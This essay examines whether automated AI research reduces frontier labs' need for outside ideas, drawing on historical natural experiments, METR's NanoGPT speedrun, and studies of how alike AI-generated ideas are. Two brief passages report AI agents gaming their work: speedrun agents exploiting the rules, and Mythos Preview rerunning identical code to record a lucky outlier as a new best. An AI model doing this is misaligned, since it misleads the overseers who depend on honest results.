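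Research compute is not fixed either. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending includes serving customers, so research compute may have grown at a different rate. If research compute did grow fourfold while labour grew tenfold, Greenblatt's formula would make the compute saved by published results about 1.7 times as valuable as before, instead of 3.5 times.

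### How much time an outside idea saves

Even an idea that a lab is certain to find by itself is worth having early. Suppose the lab would need twelve months to find it. If the lab starts working ten times faster, it needs just over one month, so an outsider can save it at most about one month.

Experiments still need compute, however, so ten times as much labour makes discoveries arrive less than ten times sooner. With fixed research compute, Greenblatt's formula reduces the twelve months to about three and a half. Cotra's two- to threefold speed-up in software would reduce them to between four and six. On these figures, an outside idea of this kind would save roughly half to two-thirds less time than it used to, rather than the nine-tenths less that a tenfold speed-up would imply.

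As research gets faster, publication delays cancel out more of the time that an outside idea saves. If a paper appears three months after its authors have the idea, a lab that would have needed twelve months to catch up still saves nine, but a lab that would have needed four saves only one. Under a six-month embargo, like the one the Financial Times reported at Google DeepMind, the second lab would save nothing, because it would have found the idea before the paper came out. Faster research therefore reduces the value of slow forms of openness, such as conference papers, more than it reduces the value of code or results that people post immediately.

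Automation shortens the time that an outside idea saves, but it can also make each month saved more valuable. Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. At that rate, staff get through ten months of work in one month. If a lab's rivals have sped up equally, a one-month lead may bring as much of an advantage as a ten-month lead once did. But if the lab mainly wants to release a product before a fixed date, a month saved is worth no more than it was before.

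### Group size and the odds of winning

Bostrom used a related argument to compare groups racing to build the first superintelligent AI. Under fully closed development, a group has to make every important discovery itself, so its odds of winning rise faster than its size. Under open development, everyone draws on a shared body of ideas and the winner is the group that adds the last one needed, so a group's odds rise roughly in proportion to its size.

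He illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Each researcher comes upon any given key idea at a rate of r per year, and building the AI takes k such ideas. The probability that one researcher finds a particular idea within y years is

p = 1 − e^(−ry),

and the probability of finding all k of them is p^k. For n researchers working together, the probability of finding a particular idea is

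q = 1 − e^(−nry),

and the probability of finding them all is q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, and its advantage grows with the number of ideas it has to find.

Suppose ry is 0.1. A lone researcher then has a 9.5% chance of finding a particular idea, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If only one idea is missing because everyone has published the others, the group is 6.6 times as likely to succeed. If nobody publishes and each must find all three ideas alone, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed.

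Before automation, getting one of the three ideas from outside raises the ten researchers' chance of success from 25% to 40%. If AI workers make the group equivalent to a hundred researchers, it is almost certain to find all three ideas by itself, so the outside idea makes practically no difference. For the lone researcher, one outside idea raises the chance of success from about 0.09% to 0.9%, and two raise it to 9.5%. In this model, the largest automated lab no longer needs openness, but anyone much smaller still does.

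AI workers also weaken a contrast Bostrom drew between open and closed development. He argued that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. Under closed development, he thought, a single company or small group was more likely to make a decisive breakthrough in algorithms than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. But if AI systems look for the breakthroughs, a group with more chips can run more researchers. Computing power then influences who wins under closed development too, and a small team is less likely to make up for its lack of chips with a clever discovery.

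All of this assumes that the key ideas are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that one of the three is a hundred times harder to find than the others. The group with the equivalent of a hundred researchers will still almost certainly find the two easier ideas, but it has only a 9.5% chance of finding the third, and therefore of succeeding. If an outsider published the third idea, the group would almost certainly succeed.

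## Ideas from outside researchers

Two natural experiments show roughly how much scientists depended on other people's ideas long before anyone automated research. In one, a war cut researchers off from foreign work. In the other, a legal agreement gave researchers free use of tools that a company had restricted.

### What outside knowledge was worth before automation

From 1914, the First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Both sides lost access to excellent research. Before the war, German scientists had received more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and British and French scientists together about 35%.

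Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how World War I disrupted the flow of research between the two sides, using records of the world's university scientists and papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of citations that went to recent work from the other side fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the other side's prewar work did not fall in this way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new research rather than unwilling to cite it.

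War disrupts research in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues isolated the effect of losing access to knowledge by comparing fields that had drawn their best ideas from different places. American biochemists had relied on leading research from abroad, and American biologists on leading research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to the other side's best work also produced less research that earned a Nobel nomination and coined fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

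Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research suffered a decline at least twice as large as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Much of the value of outside knowledge therefore came from a few exceptional papers. This matters for automated labs because exceptional ideas are the ones they are least likely to find on their own just by running more searches.

The output of the more productive half of scientists also fell 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, as that of the less productive half. Some of this gap exists because people who publish more have more output to lose. But the gap is still evidence against the idea that the strongest researchers can most easily do without everyone else, and it is consistent with inside and outside research being complements.

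A frontier lab that stops publishing is better off than these scientists, because it can still read everyone else's papers. It would suffer a comparable loss only if outsiders stopped sharing too.

The second experiment took place in American genetics, where the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering research mice. It restricted how academics could use the mice and claimed rights over discoveries they made with them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academics free use of the mice and dropped those claims.

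*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), an early draft of the study, compared citations to the papers that first described 130 of these mice with citations to papers on about 2,000 other research mice that the agreements did not cover. Once researchers had had time to respond, the agreements raised annual citations to the papers on the newly available mice by about 30%. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years to 43% later.

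Most of the extra work came from newcomers. Citations from senior researchers who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while those from previous users rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The number of new keywords attached to the citing papers rose by 26%, and the number of familiar ones hardly changed. In the published version, Murray and colleagues (2016) added that greater access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, so openness does not seem to have discouraged inventors.

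DuPont could hardly have picked these newcomers in advance, which is a strong argument for letting anyone use a research tool. But citations measure the benefit to the field, and the study does not show that DuPont gained anything. A frontier lab deciding whether to publish faces the same problem, since the field may benefit from its work much more than the lab does.

### Where AI's main advances came from

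In AI, publishing research did bring back many ideas from outside researchers. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that nearly every major leap in AI architecture came from published research that others could question and build on. His examples are attention, the transformer and mixture of experts, each of which has a mixed history.

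Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working at universities in Germany and Canada, published the attention method in 2014 as an improvement to machine translation. Earlier systems compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. With attention, the network gives every word in the original sentence a weight each time it produces a new word, so it can draw mostly on the relevant ones. Three years later, Google researchers built the transformer by removing the older components that processed words one at a time and relying on attention throughout. OpenAI used the published design for its first GPT model in 2018.

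Mixture of experts, an older idea, divides part of a network into many smaller networks, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. A model can then have far more parameters without doing much more computation per word. Researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto published the basic idea in 1991, but the hardware and engineering that made it valuable in very large language networks came later. A Google-led team made it work at that scale in 2017, and companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek have since released open-weight models that use it.

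GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) came mainly from a company. DeepSeek published it in 2024 with co-authors from two Chinese universities. It is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher reward. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward r is compared with the rest of the group:

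advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about +2.6, so training strengthens a rare success more. GRPO builds on an earlier OpenAI method that needed an additional network to estimate how well the model should have done. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computing power.

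In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) uses DeepSeek's GRPO to show how quickly a published method can spread. Other developers studied DeepSeek's papers to find out how its models performed so well, and mentions of GRPO in AI papers rose rapidly. DeepSeek had described GRPO clearly enough for others to adopt it, although it disclosed less about other parts of its work, such as its training data.

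Muon, a more recent advance, came from an open competition. It is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. At each step, Muon evens out the size of the changes across different directions, which keeps a few directions from dominating. In an April note on the competition, METR (2026) classed Muon as a breakthrough and reported its use in two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

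These histories support Landay's claim that publication mattered, although companies did much of the work. For any one lab, the outsiders with the most useful ideas often worked for competitors, several of which now publish less.

The histories also leave out discoveries the labs have kept to themselves. Anthropic's index of model capability rose between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast in the lead-up to Claude Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, and the researchers told the company they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic has not published the details. Large advances can evidently come from closed research, and in early 2026 some of the most important ideas inside a frontier lab still came from people.

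### Ideas that only pay off at large scale

In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments and earlier research on individual innovations together accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. The switch from an older type of network to the transformer accounted for much of the rest, because the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. METR infers that methods whose advantage grows this way may transfer from small experiments to frontier models, while tricks that work only at small scale probably will not.

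That finding seems to favour labs with the most computing power, but a well-equipped university group could have trained the original transformer. Google used a single machine with eight processors, and even the larger version took only three and a half days. The university group could not, however, have found out how the design would perform with thousands of times as much computing power.

Anthropic makes a similar point about ideas from its own staff, which need testing at scale before the company can rely on them. Outside ideas therefore often reach a frontier lab without that testing, and the lab does this expensive work itself. In that respect outside ideas and the lab's testing complement each other, although outside ideas still have to compete with the lab's own to be tested. Muon was tested partly because the competition had already given strong evidence that it worked.

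### The NanoGPT speedrun

That competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, provides the best public comparison between the ideas of an open community and those of AI systems. Contestants train a small language model until it predicts unseen text to a set standard. The rules also fix the dataset and the hardware, a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), but contestants may change almost everything else about the training. Each record-holder publishes their code, so the next contestant can start from it.

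METR (2026) reported in July that the training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up, over 82 records set between May 2024 and April 2026. Thirty-eight people contributed, and ten of them accounted for 90% of the improvement. As with DuPont's mice, an organiser could hardly have known in advance which ten to invite.

The contestants themselves relied heavily on outside research. For its April note, METR used an AI coding tool to classify the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, techniques that contestants had substantially adapted multiplied that by 3.0, and new inventions multiplied it by another 1.6. If every doubling of speed counts equally, direct borrowing supplied about 55% of the progress and invention about 14%.

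Borrowing mattered most early on. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, whereas about a third of the later records contained one. By then, contestants had used many of the improvements they could copy. A frontier lab has likewise already taken much of what is useful from the published literature, so it needs new ideas more than old ones.

To estimate how much work new ideas take, METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement. It also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. This gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went to ideas that failed. One contestant said the bottleneck was ideas rather than computing power,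 the reverse of what a frontier lab usually faces.

An original improvement took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a borrowed one. This roughly indicates how much effort outside research saved the contestants, who did not have to repeat the work behind the papers they used. The ratio is uncertain because it depends on the AI model's estimates, which agreed only weakly with what the contestants remembered.

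METR then had six AI models continue the competition from the 78th record, a time of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each model worked alone for up to five days with 32 GPUs and a budget of up to $10,000 for its own running costs and its experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in the timings and disappeared when METR repeated the runs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, roughly what one or two human records add.

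On METR's estimate of human costs, people could have achieved the same gains for about $2,300 and $3,300. METR calls this amount the expenditure horizon, the spending level at which human labour becomes a cheaper way to make progress than AI. The figures depend heavily on the estimate of $2,500 per 1% gain, which leaves out the work behind published papers and much of the time contestants spent thinking and talking about ideas. If a 1% gain costs people $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400. That is more than the whole budget, so the model would have been cheaper than people throughout.

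The competition's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and thought that about 70% of their ideas were good enough to accept. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, a kind of improvement that people often make. Most of the others were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models. Some changes exploited the rules, for instance by freezing part of the network just before the finish. The changes that the maintainer would accept accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

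A frontier lab could easily afford to run these agents, since $10,000 is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The more serious limit is that extra spending brought steadily less, with each doubling of the budget adding a roughly similar gain for the newer models. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches quickly outpaces a person at first. Once those branches are bare, sending it back to the same tree does not help much, but the higher apples are still as valuable to anyone who can reach them.

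Under that pattern, automation makes ordinary outside ideas redundant but barely changes the value of unusual ones. The pattern also helps explain why the same kind of AI can perform so differently in different tests. Mythos Preview made Anthropic's training code run 52 times as fast, while Opus 4.8 gained 1.5% on code that dozens of people had spent two years improving. The models and tasks differ, but the gap was probably mainly due to how much easy work was left to do.

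The speedrun does not show what people and AI can achieve together. Before METR's test, four records were credited to a person and an AI agent together. METR judged that none contained a deep idea, though it found them hard to tell apart from typical recent human records. One of the agents discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting, a mistake human contestants had missed for months. None of the teams disclosed how much computing power they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people guided the agents.

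METR's results are also becoming outdated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which all became available soon afterwards. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of problem-solving in unfamiliar game-like environments, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. A model that is so much better at exploring might find less obvious ideas. But by July the competition's record was already faster than anything the agents had achieved, and METR's August review found no clear change in the pace of new records.

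### Tests of AI's own research ideas

Using the contestants' published code to test AI is a problem because models may have been trained on it. When METR started agents from a much earlier record, it found that the models' training data already included later solutions. An agent that appears to invent something may be reproducing one of these. In this sense, some of a lab's "internal" ideas come from outside researchers who published them years before.

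An unpublished problem avoids this difficulty. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, external testers gave an early version a machine-learning task whose solution had never been made public. According to Anthropic, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement the insights that Mythos Preview found. The task's designers considered them real insights that required an understanding of algorithms.

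This is the most direct evidence that automation can make outside ideas redundant. If an outsider had published the four insights, a lab with this model would have gained a few days at most. However, the task suited AI unusually well because people had already defined the problem, the model could check its progress quickly, and the work hardly depended on other code or earlier research. The result therefore supports the view that directed automation can duplicate outside ideas on well-defined problems, but it is much weaker evidence about research in which nobody has yet decided what to look for.

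The testers also saw the model judge the quality of its own ideas poorly, test its hypotheses too little and draw overconfident conclusions. These faults and a tight time limit kept it from finding the fifth insight. The model might have found it with more time, so the result is a lower bound on what it could do.

Anthropic found similar weaknesses in its own use of Mythos Preview. In one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Several employees claimed early on that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than first claimed, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

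A lab whose AI is this bad at judging ideas has even more reason to prefer tested results from outside over untested suggestions.

Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford found a related weakness in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier experiment, experts had rated an AI model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. To test whether that advantage lasted once the ideas were carried out, the team randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the results. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, which removed the AI's earlier lead.

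The study shows why ideas shouldn't be judged by how they sound, but it tested a model from 2024 in one area of AI research, and the same people carried out the ideas from both sources. An automated lab could try many proposals without spending 100 hours of a researcher's time on each, then keep the few that worked. Poor average quality matters less when experiments need little computing power, but it still matters a lot when each one takes up a substantial share of the lab's capacity.

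In a newer test from physics, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch*, built a system in which AI agents try to disprove a hypothesis that a person supplies. In a validation study, the hypothesis predicted how quickly magnetic field lines in a plasma reconnect as electrical resistance falls. The agents designed the simulations, checked their accuracy and showed that the prediction was wrong. They then proposed two replacements, but both failed, with predicted rates 25% to 31% too low.

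The two failed hypotheses fit the pattern in the other tests, in which AI was better at working on a stated problem than at coming up with the next idea. Two is a very small sample, though, and human physicists also propose many wrong hypotheses. Zhu and Wu conclude that people should continue to judge which hypotheses deserve sustained computing power.

Results in mathematics show that AI can have original ideas despite this weakness. Zhu and Wu recount that during 2026, AI searches helped to disprove Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. They also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. These solutions could not have been in the training data. Zhu and Wu attribute the successes to the fact that finding the right construction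 takes an enormous search, but verifying it is straightforward.

AI research has some problems like this, such as making a program faster without changing its output. A lab with enough AI systems may soon have little need for outside help in solving them, but it may still need outsiders to pose new problems. Mathematicians outside the AI companies had posed all three of these questions decades earlier and had worked out why the answers would matter. A well-chosen open problem was once of little use to a lab that had nobody free to work on it, but it could be far more useful to a lab with thousands of AI researchers available.

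## Variety of research directions

A thousand AI agents may explore far fewer than a thousand research directions. Copies of one model have the same training, and a lab is likely to give them similar instructions, so they tend to try and to overlook the same ideas.

Suppose that a lab's model can find only 40% of a set of useful ideas, because nothing in its training leads it towards the rest. Each agent has a 2.5% chance of finding any particular idea within the model's reach, which works out at 1% averaged over the whole set. After n searches, the proportion of ideas still new to the lab is

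0.6 + 0.4 × 0.975^n.

With 500 agents the second term is almost zero, so 60% of the ideas remain undiscovered. About 50 independent researchers with the same average chance would leave as many. Running 5,000 agents would add almost nothing, but 20 outsiders who don't share the model's blind spot, each with the same 1% chance, would find about 18% of the ideas it missed. The outsiders don't need to be better researchers than the agents.

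Real blind spots are seldom this absolute, since an unexpected experimental result can lead a model to an idea it would not have started with. Variety also matters more for some problems than for others. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Agents that kept building on their best result so far tended to do better when improvements were plentiful, while agents that searched more broadly did better when improvements were scarce. Overall, the variety of an agent's solutions was not significantly associated with its final score. An earlier version of the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), had found that agents using the same language model tended to get better results when they explored more varied solutions. Broad search probably helps a frontier lab that has already made the easy improvements.

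### How alike AI-generated ideas are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that different language models give similar answers. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar these lists were. For 79% of the requests, the average similarity among a single model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

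Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They found that even pairs of answers expressing different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be.

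Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, using 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. To summarise the variety, they calculated an effective number of ideas,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of each comparison. Four equally common comparisons would give a value of 4. The 750 answers gave about 6.2, and the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor gave only 1.9. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and a metaphor is a long way from a research proposal. Still, the number of answers was a very poor guide to the number of ideas.

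The gap between AI and people looks smaller for research proposals. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five language models and five ways of organising their work. In each run, they gave the model five related papers and asked for a novel idea. The average distance between AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers than later human work citing those papers was.

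Part of that gap may come from writing style, because thousands of human authors write less uniformly than five models. Four of the models were also fairly small. But the gap was widest for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five, so better models may not close it.

AI agents also seem to miss much of what human researchers choose to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how closely the ideas of groups of AI agents matched those of human research communities. The groups averaged about 18% of the human level, and none reached half. This suggests that a lab relying on such agents would find many human ideas new, although a low match does not mean the AI ideas are bad.

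The strongest counter-evidence comes from social science. In an earlier project, 73 human teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams. Claude Code ran 1,058 statistical models, about three times as many as 20 randomly chosen human teams. Codex never used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, while Claude Code used it in 70% of its runs.

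Agents can evidently vary their methods when they are given the question. There is stronger evidence that they produce similar work when they choose what to propose, and choosing the question is the part of AI research that people still mostly do.

### The case for outside breadth

The robotics researcher Animesh Garg argued in July 2026 that closed labs try fewer independent ideas. Only a handful of frontier labs exist, and in each a few people decide which directions get computing power. Outside researchers have different goals, equipment and opinions about what is promising. A university group that cannot afford a larger model, for example, has a reason to look for other ways to improve results.

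The history of AI gives this argument some force. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, point out that most of the field had discarded the neural-network approach that now dominates AI, and for decades only a minority pursued it. A few closed labs following the consensus of the time might well have abandoned it. Lu, Bao and colleagues also argue that nobody can reliably tell in advance which line of research will start the next wave, which is a reason to keep several going.

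However, outsiders provide breadth only if they work on different things, and Lu and colleagues' main finding is that computer science has become less varied. They analysed 7.18 million English-language papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread across the keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly everything. It stayed roughly level until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same period AI grew from 40% of computer-science papers to more than 55%, and more than half of researchers' recorded moves between subfields were into AI.

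Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by treating each noun in the abstracts as a separate idea. A noun counted as established once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer, but declined after each jump. The number of nouns in active use grew towards a ceiling and later fell, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. It has started to bend downwards in the period of large language models too, but Lu and colleagues say they need more years of data to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology.

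Nouns are a crude measure of ideas because researchers can describe a new method in familiar words. Keywords also became more concentrated after only one of the breakthroughs, when investment and computing power were growing quickly, so the study can't show that the transformer caused the change. Some of the change may reflect AI's larger share of the field, even if research within AI is as varied as before. Falling variety in published papers also does not establish that the next breakthrough will come later, or that research inside the labs is any broader.

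The narrowing in that study began five years before ChatGPT, so it mostly reflects research done by people. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the full text of 2.5 million papers. The researchers compared the terms used in pairs of papers and found that computer-science papers had grown steadily more alike since 2015, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Variety in physics and mathematics hardly changed. Health and life sciences appeared to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of that effect disappeared when they removed standard passages such as licensing statements.

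Computer science was very open throughout these years, but the range of research directions still narrowed. Openness may have contributed, since anyone could read about the transformer and improve it instead of trying something else. A lab therefore cannot assume that thousands of outside researchers are pursuing thousands of different directions.

### Outsiders who use the same tools

AI may also make outside research less varied. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They mapped the papers so that similar topics were close together, then measured how wide an area samples of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less than the others, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Scientists who used AI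 published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations, so each had good reason to keep using it.

The study excludes computer science, and most of the AI in it is older machine learning, so it is only indirect evidence about AI research. But Hao and colleagues' explanation is relevant because they find that AI-supported work moves towards areas with the most data. AI research agents may have a similar bias towards problems with a numerical score, which they handle best.

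*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by contrast, found that papers using AI tended to be more novel. Both results can be true, because a paper can differ from everything before it and still resemble other papers from the same year. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that a thousand AI ideas could each score as novel and still follow a handful of templates.

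If outside researchers get their ideas from the same models that a lab uses, they also pick up some of the lab's blind spots. The 20 outsiders in the earlier example were useful only because they did not share those blind spots. The value of having a broad range of outside researchers therefore depends partly on whether they still think for themselves, or at least use different AI systems.

### A simulation of shared advice

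*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to study when this kind of sameness does harm. A hundred simulated researchers tried to solve a problem of 20 yes-or-no decisions, where the value of each decision depended on nine others. In each round, a researcher could copy a more successful colleague, try changing one decision, or ask an AI system about ten of the decisions. The AI recommended the most successful researcher's current choices on those ten.

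This uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. It still improved the final result if researchers used it moderately and the ten decisions were mostly unrelated to the other ten. When the two sets were closely connected, advice that worked for one researcher often did not suit another, and heavy use left the group worse off than having no AI.

The advice nearly always helped at first. Researchers who could explore only five decisions themselves kept a small part of that gain, but those who could explore fifteen often ended up worse off, because the group settled on one approach too early. If the result also holds for real research, uniformity could harm a frontier lab more than a weaker group.

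The AI in this simulation shows everyone what the current leader is doing but does no searching of its own. A public leaderboard with open code would do the same. The simulation is therefore as much a reason to worry about instant copying as about AI. When Fazelpour and colleagues made researchers copy each other more often, the group again improved faster at first but explored less in the long run.

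They also tested two remedies. Recommending the approach of a randomly chosen researcher from the top tenth helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. Advice tailored to each researcher's other decisions helped in a much wider range of cases, but this version of the AI always identified the best single change to make, which no real system does.

### Whether labs can create their own variety

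A lab running 500 agents can vary them by using several models and giving them different instructions and goals. If five models each missed 60% of useful ideas, independently of one another, together they would miss only about 8%. But the evidence so far suggests that the ideas different models miss overlap a great deal. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, so using different models closed only about a third of the gap between AI and human variety.

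Changing the instructions has a similarly limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the answers spread out almost three times as widely, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. *IdeaTaste* compared four ways of directing its agents. The variety of papers the agents cited differed about threefold between methods, but how well their ideas matched human ideas hardly changed.

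These tests cover only what a user can do with a finished model. A lab can also train models on different data, or reward them for unusual proposals that turn out to work. It can record what every agent has tried and assign the next one something different, which nobody can do for thousands of independent outsiders. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that large groups of AI scientists will need this kind of coordination to avoid redundant work and keep their projects diverse. But whoever coordinates the agents still has to decide which unusual directions deserve computing power, so one research taste again shapes what all of them work on.

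### Whether secrecy makes labs more different

Closed labs may explore more widely as a group because they cannot copy one another. If no lab had published the transformer, rivals might have spent longer on other designs. The simulation supports this, since less copying preserved more variety.

So far, secrecy has not made the labs' models very different. Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between answers from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI had stopped publishing its methods. They suggest that shared data or training on other models' output might explain such similarities. Labs also hire one another's staff and can study one another's products. If the labs did diverge, a lab whose approach failed would gain nothing from a rival's success until it learned how the rival did it.

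Bostrom argued that open development may make AI systems more alike, because labs can more easily use the same code and algorithms instead of inventing their own. He was concerned about safety, since systems built from one template could all have the same flaw, but such systems could also miss the same ideas. He considered the overall effect ambiguous because openness also allows more developers to take part.

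If a lab that wants variety from outsiders published its best methods, more people would be able to contribute, but many of them would start working on directions that the lab's own agents already cover. Publishing an unsolved problem or a list of failed approaches would carry less of that risk.

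## Criticism and checking by outsiders

Outsiders can also find errors that a lab's own staff have missed. They can test whether a result holds up with different data, hardware and experimenters. When someone with nothing to gain from a claim tries to refute it and fails, everyone else has a reason to believe the lab. AI systems inside a lab can do some of this work, but how much depends on the kind of claim.

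### Claims that a machine can check

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted the result on X without first writing a paper, and included links to an online calculator so that anyone could check it. Other people confirmed it, and within a day mathematicians including Terence Tao were writing about it.

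The conjecture is about maps that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can always undo the first. Alpöge's counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns

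u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), and

2x − 3x²y − x³z,

where u = 1 + xy. Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo that, because the output does not reveal which of the two points it came from.

Mathematicians had failed to find such a map for 87 years, but checking this one takes a few minutes of algebra. A reader can do it without trusting Anthropic or knowing how Claude found the map.

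Most proofs are long chains of reasoning, which mathematicians can check with a proof assistant such as Lean. The author, human or AI, writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language. Lean treats the proof as a computer program and the statement as a specification that the program must meet. For instance, a proof that A implies B is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or an earlier result by fixed rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

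An AI system can therefore produce thousands of wrong proofs without misleading anyone. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof depends on, which exposes any step the author assumed without proof, so a referee has little left to check for correctness.

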